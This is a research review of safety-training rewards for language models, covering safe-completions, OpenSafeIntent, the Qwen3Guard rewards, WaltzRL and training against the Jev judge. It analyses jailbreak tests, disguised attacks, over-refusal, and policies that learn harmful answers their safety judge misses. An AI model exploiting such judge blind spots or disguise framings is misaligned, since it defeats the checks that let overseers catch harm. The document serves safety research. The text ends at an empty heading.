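On the biology prompts, GPT-5 gave fewer unsafe answers than o3, and the ones it gave were less dangerous. Among the unsafe answers, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

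The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 was larger than the one in the controlled pair, and the team suggests this is because stronger models learn safe-completion better. That is plausible, since it takes some skill to find a useful part of a risky request that is safe to answer. But a stronger model might also have improved on o3 with refusal training, and there is no refusal-trained GPT-5 to compare.

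### Ordinary traffic and adaptive attacks

The prompts in these tests came from ordinary ChatGPT use. Some users were probably disguising harmful requests, but nobody rewrote the prompts in response to the tested models' answers. An adaptive attacker does, and can keep rewriting until a prompt works.

The results by intent don't isolate disguised attacks either, because the classifier used only the prompt. It would probably label a clumsily disguised attack as dual-use or malicious, but it would label a very well disguised one as benign. On benign prompts, the two controlled versions were about equally safe.

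Later OpenAI models can score very differently on ordinary prompts and on attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, includes both kinds of test, run without the additional safeguards used in deployment. The standard biology test draws on synthetic, red-team and production prompts. The jailbreak test uses prompts from attacker models, such as GPT-Red, that were instructed to break earlier GPT models. The table gives safety scores as percentages for the most severe biology prompts.

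| Model | Standard biology test | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 98.2% |

The two older models were bound to do badly on the jailbreak test because the attackers wrote its prompts to defeat such models. The low scores show that a model can look safe on a broad set of risky prompts and still have weaknesses an attacker can find, but they don't measure how often these models fail in normal use.

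OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's improvement to new adversarial training. Half of the jailbreak test prompts came from an attacker model whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training, so the improvement extends somewhat beyond known attacks. If the older models had safe-completion training, as seems likely, scoring the answer wasn't enough to make them robust. They may also have needed training on attacks with harder disguises.

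### OpenSafeIntent: the same task with three intents

The ignition prompts are a single pair, but *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same kind of inconsistency systematically, with 115 sets of matched prompts. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version, for a total of 805 prompts. The versions are meant to match in subject, detail and difficulty, so that a change in a model's behaviour reflects the stated intent rather than the topic.

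GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, starting mostly from topics in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them for intent and consistency, and four computer science students then reviewed them. The students judged that 97.8% of the dual-use prompts really had both kinds of use and 92.8% of the prompts sounded human.

Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models, from the small Qwen3 4B to GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer for harm and helpfulness, and unsafe answers received a utility of zero. This is the same as OpenAI's product of safety and helpfulness, except that safety is either 0 or 1. The slightly unsafe answer that scored 0.56 above would therefore score zero here if the grader judged it unsafe. GPT-5.4 had the highest average utility, 0.56, and the average across models was 0.42.

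Two models can have the same average safety score but differ in consistency. Suppose one model answers all three versions safely for two-thirds of the tasks and none safely for the rest, while another fails on exactly one version of every task. Both give safe answers two-thirds of the time, but the second never answers all three versions of a task safely. The researchers therefore also counted the tasks for which all three answers were safe. GPT-5.4 did better than Llama 3.1 8B on this measure, although their average safety was similar.

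#### Rewording a dual-use request

The paraphrases test whether a model's answers to the same dual-use request stay safe when the wording changes. On average, the 20 models answered all five wordings safely in 53.2% of sets and all five unsafely in 21.4%. In the remaining 25.4%, the answers were mixed, so a user who received a safe answer could have obtained an unsafe one by rephrasing the question slightly.

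GPT-5.4's utility varied by an average of 0.27 across wordings of the same request, but by only 0.08 among its safe answers. Most of its inconsistency therefore came from switching between safe and unsafe answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's utility varied by 0.23 even among safe answers, so the wording of a request also affected how much help its users got.

GPT-5.4 wrote these paraphrases to preserve the meaning and ambiguity of the original, not to attack a particular model. Someone searching for a wording that defeats the model would presumably succeed more often.

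#### Abstract answers and reframed answers

One of the three options in safe-completion training is high-level guidance without operational detail. To see how well this works, Uppaal and colleagues sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. Outright refusals were too rare to analyse.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer to the original question | 22.0% | 58.1% |
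| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 21.6% | 52.1% |

High-level answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones. An answer that leaves out the steps can still be risky if it explains which weakness to exploit and why it works. For the course request, an abstract account of what makes staff trust a fraudulent email could help an attacker write one. A concrete checklist for verifying a suspicious message changes the task and would probably also be more useful to the course author.

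The table doesn't prove that reframing a request makes an answer safer. The style of each answer was left to the models, which may have given abstract answers mainly to the riskiest questions, and those would be harder to answer safely in any style. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on a judge that treats a lack of detail as a sign of safety. The results by task raise the same doubt, since models kept all three versions safe most often when the task called for a plan or procedure and did much worse on explanations and troubleshooting, where the harm is less obvious.

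OpenAI's reward can in principle handle this problem, because its safety model can give a harmful overview a low score. Its rules count ideas and troubleshooting as possible forms of facilitation. In practice, this depends on how well the safety model detects harm in a general explanation, and OpenAI hasn't published the model's accuracy on such answers.

The same data offer some support for the method, because a careful answer to an ambiguous request doesn't have to be much less useful. When a model's answers to the benign and dual-use versions of a task were both safe, the dual-use answer's utility was only 0.04 lower on average.

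#### Recognising a risk and acting on it

Uppaal and colleagues also investigated why models gave unsafe answers. They showed each model the dual-use prompts it had failed on, without its earlier answers, and asked whether it should answer freely, answer within limits or refuse. A model that chose to answer freely had apparently missed the risk, while one that chose limits or refusal had recognised the risk when asked but hadn't acted on it in its earlier answer.

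GPT-5.4's failures were more often of the second kind, which the researchers consider consistent with safe-completion training. If they are right, GPT-5.4 has learned when to hold back but doesn't always do so when writing an answer. A reward that gives partial credit to slightly unsafe answers could encourage this, though the test can't establish the cause. Asking a model how it should respond also draws its attention to the risk, so in some of these failures it may not have noticed the risk while answering.

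#### How reliable the grades are

The exact percentages deserve some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every answer and was also one of the models tested. On dual-use prompts, its harm scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a four-point scale. Individual annotators differed from the other annotators by 0.56 points, so people also found these answers hard to rate. The grader's scores were much closer to the human ratings on benign and malicious prompts. This problem could affect response-level gates in general, because the answers that most need a reliable safety score seem to be the hardest to score.

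### Whether OpenAI still uses the method

OpenAI used safe-completions in all of its GPT-5 models. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the safety approach as largely unchanged. The GPT-6 Astra card still has a section on safe completions, as does the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in late October for GPT-6.1 Terra.

So OpenAI seems to have kept the approach, but this evidence doesn't show whether it still multiplies helpfulness by safety. The main metric in the GPT-6 Astra card, the "safe completion rate", measures whether the model's responses and actions stay within the rules. A bare refusal would normally pass, so a model trained with a quite different reward could also score highly. OpenAI tests separately for needless refusals and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures.

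OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra with an adjustable boundary, and in deployment it applies a stricter setting to accounts that seem to pose a higher risk. For cybersecurity, the strict setting rules out most of the dual-use help that the model normally gives. This partly solves the problem of two people sending the same words, because the system can use an account's history as well as the prompt. An attacker with a clean account would still get the same treatment as the course author.

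Refusals remain important in the newest models. Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that OpenAI adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a related problem that outside testing found before the November release. An early version tested without its separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Every version with the full deployment safeguards had refused the requests from the start, so testing only the complete system would not have revealed the weakness in the model itself.

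## Qwen3Guard and WaltzRL: penalising unsafe answers and needless refusals together

OpenAI's product reward discourages bare refusals only by giving them a low helpfulness score. The rewards used by the Qwen team and in WaltzRL, a method from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, account for refusals explicitly. The Qwen team penalises every refusal, whatever the prompt. WaltzRL penalises a refusal only when the prompt counts as harmless, so its reward still depends on a judgement of the prompt.

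### A reward for safety alone

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer with or without written reasoning. The team trained it with two rewards, the first of which covers only safety. For a prompt $x$, reasoning $t$ and answer $y$, it is

$$r(x, t, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the guard labels both } t \text{ and } y \text{ safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

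The guard is the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, and its "controversial" label counts as not safe here.

A refusal and a useful safe answer both score 1, but refusing is the more reliable way to get that score, as with the first term of MAGIC's reward.

The training prompts did not offset this, because they were all harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, some plain and some disguised. To keep only prompts with a useful training signal, the team also had Qwen3-4B answer each prompt eight times and dropped those whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This removed any disguised prompt that drew unsafe answers all eight times. If the filter relied on the guard's labels, it also removed any disguised prompt whose harmful answers the guard always missed.

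### Adding helpfulness and a refusal penalty

The second reward, the hybrid, uses a helpfulness score $H$ from a preference model called WorldPM:

$$r(x, t, y) = \begin{cases} \min(-10, H(x, y)) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, H(x, y)) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal} \\ H(x, y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

No term in the reward depends on a label of the prompt, so a disguise can't change the reward by causing the prompt to be mislabelled. It can still affect the scores from the guard and WorldPM, because both take the prompt as input. However, the reward penalises refusing an openly harmful request as much as refusing a harmless one.

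Take the attacker's course request again, with invented helpfulness scores of 4 for a finished phishing email and 2 for a safe explanation. A refusal earns −5. If the guard catches a share $d$ of the emails, an email earns on average

$$4(1 - d) - 10d = 4 - 14d$$

The email earns a higher reward than a refusal unless the guard catches at least 64% of the emails, but the safe explanation earns more than the email once the guard catches more than 14%. The hybrid therefore depends heavily on the policy finding a safe answer that doesn't count as a refusal. This could be difficult, because the guard's instructions define a refusal as declining to answer or not complying with the request. The user asked for a sample email, so the guard might classify an explanation of warning signs as a refusal.

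### Results with the two rewards

The team tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts from WildJailbreak. They used WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, a much larger Qwen model, as safety judges to avoid grading the models with the same classifier used to train them. All figures are percentages.

| Mode and reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refused | Arena-Hard win rate | AIME 2025 maths | GPQA science |
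|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 41.7 |
| No reasoning, safety only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 42.0 |
| No reasoning, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning, before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 55.9 |
| Reasoning, safety only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 53.1 |
| Reasoning, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 51.2 |

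With the safety-only reward, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly every test prompt. The 96.6% refusal rate isn't broken down into harmful and benign prompts. If it covers all 2,210 prompts, the model answered only about 75, so it must have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign ones.

Yet its maths scores held up, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of ordinary requests, fell by only one or two points. A model that refused every request would have done far worse, so the policy seems to have learned to refuse prompts that look like attacks.

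The hybrid reward made the model much safer while reducing refusals below their starting level. The training method and prompt source were the same, so the reward almost certainly caused the difference, though the team didn't test the helpfulness score and the refusal penalty separately. TARS needed harmless prompts to stop its policy from refusing too much, and *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) also mixes them in for this reason. The hybrid reward prevented excessive refusals even though training used only harmful prompts.

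In one published example, the user asks how someone might stage a grandmother's fall down the stairs, supposedly for a thriller. Before training, Qwen3-4B wrote a plot with a rigged step and a cover-up. After hybrid training, it gave advice on motive, misdirection and consequences, but no method for staging the fall.

The size of the safety gain depends on the judge. Hybrid training without reasoning cut unsafe answers from 35.3% to 1.9% as judged by WildGuard, and from 52.5% to 13.5% as judged by Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B therefore flagged about 1.5 times as many answers as WildGuard before training and about 7 times as many after. The policy may have learned to write answers that get past small safety classifiers such as Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. Borderline answers are also hard to grade. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, a 2026 audit of language models' safety behaviour, compared two judges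 and found a correlation of 0.990 on over-refusal but only 0.356 on harmful compliance. The safety-only model almost always refused, so its answers left little room for disagreement.

Both Qwen rewards penalise unsafe reasoning, and Kim and Kumar's work also raises a doubt about doing so. They gave 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts to four reasoning models, including Qwen3-4B. The reasoning mostly stayed safe, and when it turned harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar argue that a model that avoids thinking about unsafe interpretations can't tell ambiguous prompts apart and defaults to refusing. On prompts from their harmful dataset, they therefore reward harmful reasoning, up to a cap, together with a safe final answer. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety and refusal better than a TARS model of the same size.

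Qwen3-4B was also an easy model to improve. In *aiXamine* (2026), the newer Qwen3.5-4B scores 98.6 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, so the same reward might improve a current model much less.

### WaltzRL: a second model that suggests revisions

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train two models together, both starting from Llama 3.1 8B. A conversation agent answers the user. A feedback agent reads the prompt and the answer, decides whether the answer is unsafe or an over-refusal, and writes advice. If the feedback agent finds either problem, the conversation agent receives the advice and revises its answer once.

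The conversation agent's reward is

$$R_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The feedback agent's main reward is the improvement it causes, $R_c(\text{revised}) - R_c(\text{original})$. The agent gains 1 for repairing a bad answer and loses 1 for spoiling a good one. The improvement counts only if the agent also labelled the original answer correctly. When Zhang and colleagues removed this condition, the agent's labels became less accurate.

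WaltzRL first trains the feedback agent alone and then both agents together, on 10,000 disguised attacks from WildJailbreak and 10,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the system refused benign prompts. The filter, Llama Guard 4, turns any exchange it classifies as unsafe into a refusal.

| System | WildJailbreak attacks | FORTRESS attacks | OR-Bench refusals | FORTRESS refusals |
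|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 40.4% | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with filter | 16.0% | 11.0% | 48.7% | 11.0% |
| Trained on $R_c$, no feedback agent | 13.2% | 22.8% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Trained on $R_c$, with filter | 7.3% | 8.4% | 20.7% | 9.2% |
| Two untrained agents | 19.4% | 17.0% | 18.3% | 7.0% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 5.4% |

WaltzRL cut successful attacks on WildJailbreak from 39.0% to 4.6% and refusals on OR-Bench from 45.3% to 9.9%. Its training used no ordinary helpfulness prompts, and the conversation agent's general knowledge scores hardly changed.

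### How much depends on the feedback agent in deployment

Unlike the gates in earlier sections, part of WaltzRL keeps running after training, so the figures in its last row describe the two agents working together. Zhang and colleagues tested the trained conversation agent alone for general ability, but don't report its attack success or over-refusal rates.

The nearest substitute, the model trained on $R_c$ without a feedback agent, achieved about three-quarters of WaltzRL's improvement on WildJailbreak attacks and 94% of its improvement on OR-Bench refusals. On FORTRESS, which supplied no training prompts, it achieved only about half of WaltzRL's reduction in successful attacks. The feedback agent therefore seems to matter most for unfamiliar attacks.

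These comparisons don't separate what the feedback agent contributed during training from what it contributes in deployment. However, the training curves show that revised answers still earned a notably higher reward than first answers at the end of training, so some of the gain requires running the feedback agent. It intervened on 48.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts and 43.1% of the OR-Bench ones, but on only 6.7% of ordinary requests from AlpacaEval.

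Another problem is that WildGuard both supplied the harm labels for the training reward and graded the answers to the test attacks. If the conversation agent had learned to write harmful answers that WildGuard misses, the test would count them as safe. WildGuard flagged only a seventh as many unsafe answers from the hybrid Qwen model as Qwen3-235B did, so the 4.6% figure could be a considerable underestimate. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks are stronger.

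### The prompt label inside "over-refusal"

WaltzRL's reward appears to depend only on the response, but its definition of over-refusal brings the prompt back:

$$\text{over-refusal} = \text{the prompt is not harmful} \;\wedge\; \text{the response is a refusal}$$

WildGuard classifies whether the response is a refusal. Each prompt's harm label comes from its source dataset, so every WildJailbreak attack counts as harmful and every OR-Bench prompt as benign. WaltzRL therefore combines a response-level condition for harm with a prompt-level gate for refusals.

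*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal differently, as refusing "even when a safe and plausible answer is possible". By that definition, flatly refusing the attacker's course request would be an over-refusal, because the model could have explained how to spot phishing emails instead. WaltzRL's rule would accept the refusal if the request came from the harmful dataset.

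Three language models voted on whether each rewritten prompt in OR-Bench was safe. Because these models sometimes reacted to alarming words, Cui and colleagues rechecked some rejected prompts. They had a model with little safety training answer each one, and added the prompt to the benign set if the voting models judged the answer safe. Some prompt labels therefore depended on a response.

The vote let through 16% of the prompts that experts labelled toxic. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the candidates were toxic, 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be. At that rate, about 180 of WaltzRL's 10,000 prompts would be toxic, though they believe the true share is lower. People also disagree about whether these prompts are toxic. In *ORFuzz* (2025), between 5% and 97.5% of users considered a "benign" OR-Bench prompt toxic, depending on the prompt.

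One of WaltzRL's published examples is a question about "legitimate methods to disguise the source of income". The conversation agent refused, the feedback agent labelled this an over-refusal, and the revised answer discussed blind trusts and offshore accounts. That may be reasonable help with financial privacy, but someone planning to launder money could have sent the same question.

### When a disguised attack counts as benign

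Suppose the attacker's course request ends up with a benign label. The conversation agent's rewards are then as follows:

| Response | Prompt labelled harmful (correct) | Prompt labelled benign (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0 |
| Safe answer | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answer, detected | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer, missed | 1 | 1 |

With the wrong label, a refusal earns no more than a phishing email that the judge catches. If the judge catches a share $d$ of the emails, an email earns $1 - d$ on average, which is more than a refusal earns unless $d = 1$. The safe explanation always earns the full reward. As in Self-RedTeam, the wrong label pushes the policy away from refusing but not necessarily towards harm.

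If a share $m$ of the prompts with one style of disguise have the wrong label, a refusal averages $1 - m$. The email then does better whenever

$$d < m$$

At a labelling error rate of 1.8%, complying would be the better choice only if the judge missed more than 98% of the emails. But if one style of disguise fooled the labellers 60% of the time, refusing wouldn't be the better choice even if the judge caught half of the resulting emails.

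WaltzRL, like TARS, avoids most such errors by using the source as the label. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another safeguard, which is to give the refusal judge the intent of the seed behind each jailbreak during training.

Labelling by source can also teach the model a shortcut when the two sources look different. WaltzRL's harmful prompts are elaborate attacks, while Cui and colleagues told their rewriting model to avoid fictional and theoretical framing. The conversation agent could earn a high reward by refusing elaborate scenarios and answering plain questions that contain alarming words. Zhang and colleagues don't report refusals on WildJailbreak's benign look-alikes, which would help reveal this shortcut. The low refusal rate on FORTRESS is only weak evidence against it, since the rate was already 6.0% before training.

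Prompts in deployment have no source label, so the feedback agent has to judge whether a refusal was needless. Both of its labels matched the reference labels on 70.1% of WildJailbreak prompts and 60.6% of OR-Bench prompts. If it mistakes a disguised attack for a benign request, it can advise the conversation agent to abandon a correct refusal.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the feedback agent's advice with a stock sentence based on the correct labels, which left OR-Bench refusals at 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for WaltzRL. They conclude that detailed advice matters most for turning a refusal into an answer. Detailed advice based on a wrong judgement could be just as effective at turning a correct refusal into a harmful answer, though the conversation agent might still find a safe way to reply.

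## Jev: what happens when a model is trained against a judge of responses

Any reward that depends on the response needs a judge, and training rewards the policy for harmful answers that the judge passes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm a commercial judge called Jev missed while two policies were trained on its scores.

TypeSafe released Jev in September 2026. A developer supplies a question with a fixed set of answers, and Jev returns a probability for each instead of writing text. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) gives a price of 0.042 US dollars per million input tokens, and the judge calls for a full training run in the study cost about two dollars. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) notes that Jev's architecture, training data and reward are not public, so outsiders can learn about its errors only by testing it.

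### The confidence threshold

For each response, Lee and colleagues ask Jev whether it meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society. If $p$ is the probability that it does, Jev's confidence is

$$c = \max(p, 1 - p)$$

Jev's verdict is final when $c$ is at least 0.93. Below that, a stronger judge can decide instead. A response with $p = 0.03$ counts as safe, one with $p = 0.98$ counts as harmful, and one with $p = 0.6$ is uncertain. The team chose 0.93 because it was the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts on 100 calibration items were correct.

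Lee and colleagues call this threshold a gate. It determines only which judge to trust, not how much weight safety and helpfulness get. In most of their runs, the stronger judge plays no part in the reward, and the threshold only defines which of Jev's errors count as confident.

Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge can work well for ordinary evaluation. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,610 pairs of responses and got slightly better accuracy than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. But Jev's confidence predicted its errors less well when the worse response had the more elaborate style. This is a concern for disguised attacks, which often elicit polished answers.

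### The prompt label still selects the reward

Jev scores responses, but a prompt-level gate decides which question it answers. In the version of the reward that worked best,

$$R(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 - p_{\text{harm}} & \text{if } x \text{ is labelled harmful} \\ h/4 - p_{\text{refusal}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is Jev's expected helpfulness rating from 0 to 4. The labels come from the source datasets, as in WaltzRL.

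If the attacker's course request is labeled harmful, a refusal and a safe explanation can both earn nearly 1. If it is labeled benign, the reward doesn't measure harm, so a finished phishing email with a helpfulness rating of 3.6 and a refusal probability of 0.02 would earn 0.88. The safe explanation could score poorly because the refusal question also covers "answering only a sanitized different question". With a rating of 2 and a refusal probability of 0.8, it would earn −0.3. A wrong label could therefore do more damage here than in Self-RedTeam or WaltzRL, where the safe explanation still earned the full reward.

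The study measures harm only on prompts labelled harmful, where helpfulness doesn't count, so it tests the safety judge that a response-level gate would need, but not the complete gate.

### Counting the harm that passes

A confident miss is a harmful response that Jev passes as safe with a confidence of at least 0.93. Let $M$ be the number of confident misses, $H$ the number of harmful responses and $N$ the number of all responses to harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues track two quantities:

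$$\text{share} = \frac{M}{H}, \qquad \text{amount} = \frac{M}{N}$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful early in training, and Jev confidently passes 10 of them. The share of harmful responses that it passes is 10%, and the amount is 1% of all responses. Later, 20 of 1,000 are harmful and Jev confidently passes 4. The share has doubled to 20%, but the amount has fallen to 0.4%. Lee and colleagues call this concentration. Training has reduced both visible and hidden harm, but it has reduced visible harm faster.

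If 60 responses were still harmful later on and Jev passed 30 of them, the harmful responses that Jev passed would have risen to 3% of all responses. This is escape, in which the policy produces more of the harm that the judge misses. Escape can occur even when the overall harm rate falls, as it would have here, from 100 harmful responses to 60.

The team used Qwen3Guard as its main reference judge of which responses were really harmful, and gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as a second one. Neither judge affected the reward.

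### Jev's errors before training

Lee and colleagues first tested Jev on human-labelled responses from WildGuardTest. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Training a policy on Jev's scores should therefore do little to discourage harmless responses, but it could give some harmful ones a high reward.

The 95% accuracy rule allows this many misses because most of the test responses were harmless. Jev was confident about roughly 1,300 of the 1,609 responses, so 30 errors are only about 2% of its confident verdicts. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would cut the confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses but would also send 63% of all responses to the stronger judge.

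Other classifiers make many of the same errors as Jev. With each classifier's threshold set to leave the same proportion of responses uncertain, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of the 30 responses that Jev missed, and WildGuard confidently missed 16. If its errors were independent of Jev's, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three. This also makes Self-RedTeam's change of judge from WildGuard to Qwen3Guard less reassuring, because a new classifier may make the same errors as the old one.

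A newer version of Jev had 29 confident misses on the same test and still no confident false alarms.

### Training against the judge

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. Each step used 32 prompts with 8 responses each, for a total of 76,800 responses per run. The pool of 12,000 prompts was 40% harmful, 30% borderline and 30% ordinary. Training updated a small add-on module and left the original weights frozen.

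The table shows passed harm for Llama as a percentage of responses to harmful prompts, with Qwen3Guard as the reference. The first figure covers the first 50 steps and the second covers steps 150 to 299. The last column gives each finished policy's attack success rate on HarmBench, which was 28.7% before training. Each variant had two runs. The stronger judge was GPT-4o mini.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Passed harm, run 1 | Passed harm, run 2 | HarmBench attack success |
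|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1.48 → 0.54 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 4.0%, 15.3% |
| Jev's probability, with helpfulness rewarded on other prompts | 1.25 → 0.47 | 1.43 → 0.47 | 1.7%, 3.3% |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | 2.41 → 3.93 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 16.3%, 16.7% |
| Jev's probability, with GPT-4o mini for uncertain cases | 1.58 → 2.59 | 1.65 → 2.27 | 2.3%, 9.7% |
| GPT-4o mini's verdict as 0 or 1 | 1.67 → 2.71 | 2.17 → 2.60 | 6.0%, 7.7% |
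| WildGuard's probability | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 4.0%, 6.3% |

The team trained with the probability reward 11 times across the two policies, with and without the helpfulness term and with different training settings. The amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs, but the drop was statistically significant in only seven. With gpt-oss as the reference, it fell in 10. The share usually rose, so the typical result was concentration.

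Turning Jev's probability into a yes-or-no reward, 1 if $p$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, reversed this, and passed harm rose significantly in both runs. HarmBench attack success still fell, so a team relying on that benchmark would have missed the increase. The rise was largest on medical and mental-health prompts, at 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points, though gpt-oss's judgments showed no significant change there. Lee and colleagues didn't try this reward on Qwen.

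### Why the form of the reward might matter

Suppose the policy answers the attacker's course request with four refusals and four phishing emails that Jev misclassifies as harmless. Jev gives each refusal a harm probability of 0.001 and each email 0.05, so all eight pass by a wide margin. With the probability reward, each refusal gets 0.999 and each email gets 0.95. The gap is small, but GRPO's normalisation still gives the refusals an advantage of +1 and the emails −1. With the yes-or-no reward, all eight responses get 1, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

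If a group also contains blunter emails that Jev catches, the yes-or-no reward reinforces the subtle emails exactly as much as the refusals. The probability reward would still be higher for the refusals.

The training data fit this account. On Llama, all eight rewards were identical in 92% of the harmful-prompt groups under the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. Lee and colleagues also found that rewards in the remaining groups were much more spread out under the yes-or-no version, but GRPO's normalisation should cancel most of that difference. They didn't test rewards with three or five levels, which would show how finely graded the reward needs to be.

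The form of the reward can't explain all the changes in passed harm. Passed harm also rose, though not significantly, when GPT-4o mini replaced Jev's score only in uncertain cases. On Qwen, it fell even when GPT-4o mini gave a yes-or-no verdict on every response to a harmful prompt.

### What this means for a response-level gate

With a response-level gate, a harmful answer to a disguised attack can earn a high reward only if the judge fails to recognize the answer as harmful, whether or not the prompt was flagged. Jev's confident misses show that this can happen even when the judge is well calibrated on average.

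Llama 2's threshold resembles the yes-or-no reward, because on an unflagged prompt the safety score no longer affects the reward once it exceeds 0.15. The threshold had a recall of only 0.55, so many unsafe responses could have passed it during training, though nobody has measured whether any did.

OpenAI's product of safety and helpfulness keeps the detail in the safety score, but it also rewards helpfulness on harmful prompts, which the Jev study didn't do. In that study, a refusal to a harmful prompt could earn slightly more than an email Jev missed. Under the product, an email scoring 0.95 on both safety and helpfulness would earn 0.90, while a bare refusal might earn 0.1 despite its slightly higher safety score. The falls in all 11 runs therefore don't show that a product reward would avoid escape.

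### Probabilities don't always prevent exploitation

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school maths problems, rewarding them with a judge's calibrated probability that the answer was correct. With a 3-billion-parameter judge and a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a weaker judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 9%. Across the 12 pairings of judge and policy, policies tended to exploit less accurate judges more deeply.

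Harmful prompts may be easier to train on safely because the policy can always earn a high reward by refusing, whereas a weak maths model can't simply choose to answer correctly. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) also trained on maths problems in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, and their results provide some support for this explanation. They saw exploitation only on hard problems, where a worthless answer that fools the judge is often the only rewarded answer in its group.

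Lyu and colleagues also predict which of the judge's flaws a policy will exploit first by multiplying how often the starting policy writes a certain kind of answer by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The kind with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while using the judge's error rate alone gave the right prediction in only six. They had fine-tuned the starting policy to produce these kinds of answers because it hardly ever did so naturally.

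If the same rule holds for safety, testing the judge alone isn't enough. Suppose a judge passes 90% of phishing emails written as poems and 40% of those framed as classroom exercises. If the policy writes 1 poem and 20 classroom versions in every 1,000 responses, the judge passes about 0.9 poems and 8 classroom emails, so the classroom framing is the greater risk even though the judge catches a larger share of those emails.

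### Would a stronger judge catch the misses?

Two people labelled 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs with the probability reward. They marked as harmful 10 responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught the same one. A second judge that checked only uncertain cases would have skipped all 10, and these results suggest that checking every response would have helped little.

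But the human labels are also uncertain, because the two annotators often disagreed and never both labeled the same confident miss harmful. Some of the 10 may be borderline answers that the stronger judges reasonably passed. Only 13.3% of the responses that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard marked unsafe or controversial were harmful according to the final human labels, so the amounts in the table probably overstate the harm considerably.

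Delegating uncertain cases to GPT-4o mini also made the policy more cautious. Among the audited uncertain cases, GPT-4o mini flagged 7 of the 9 harmful responses, but also 58% of the harmless ones. When the reward included its verdicts, Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench's hardest borderline prompts ended at 50% and 39%, compared with 26% and 16% when the reward used Jev's probability alone.

Stronger judges may add little on other tasks too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao, 2026) found that language-model judges checking answers against a list of criteria mostly failed where Jev did.

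### Refusing first and answering afterwards

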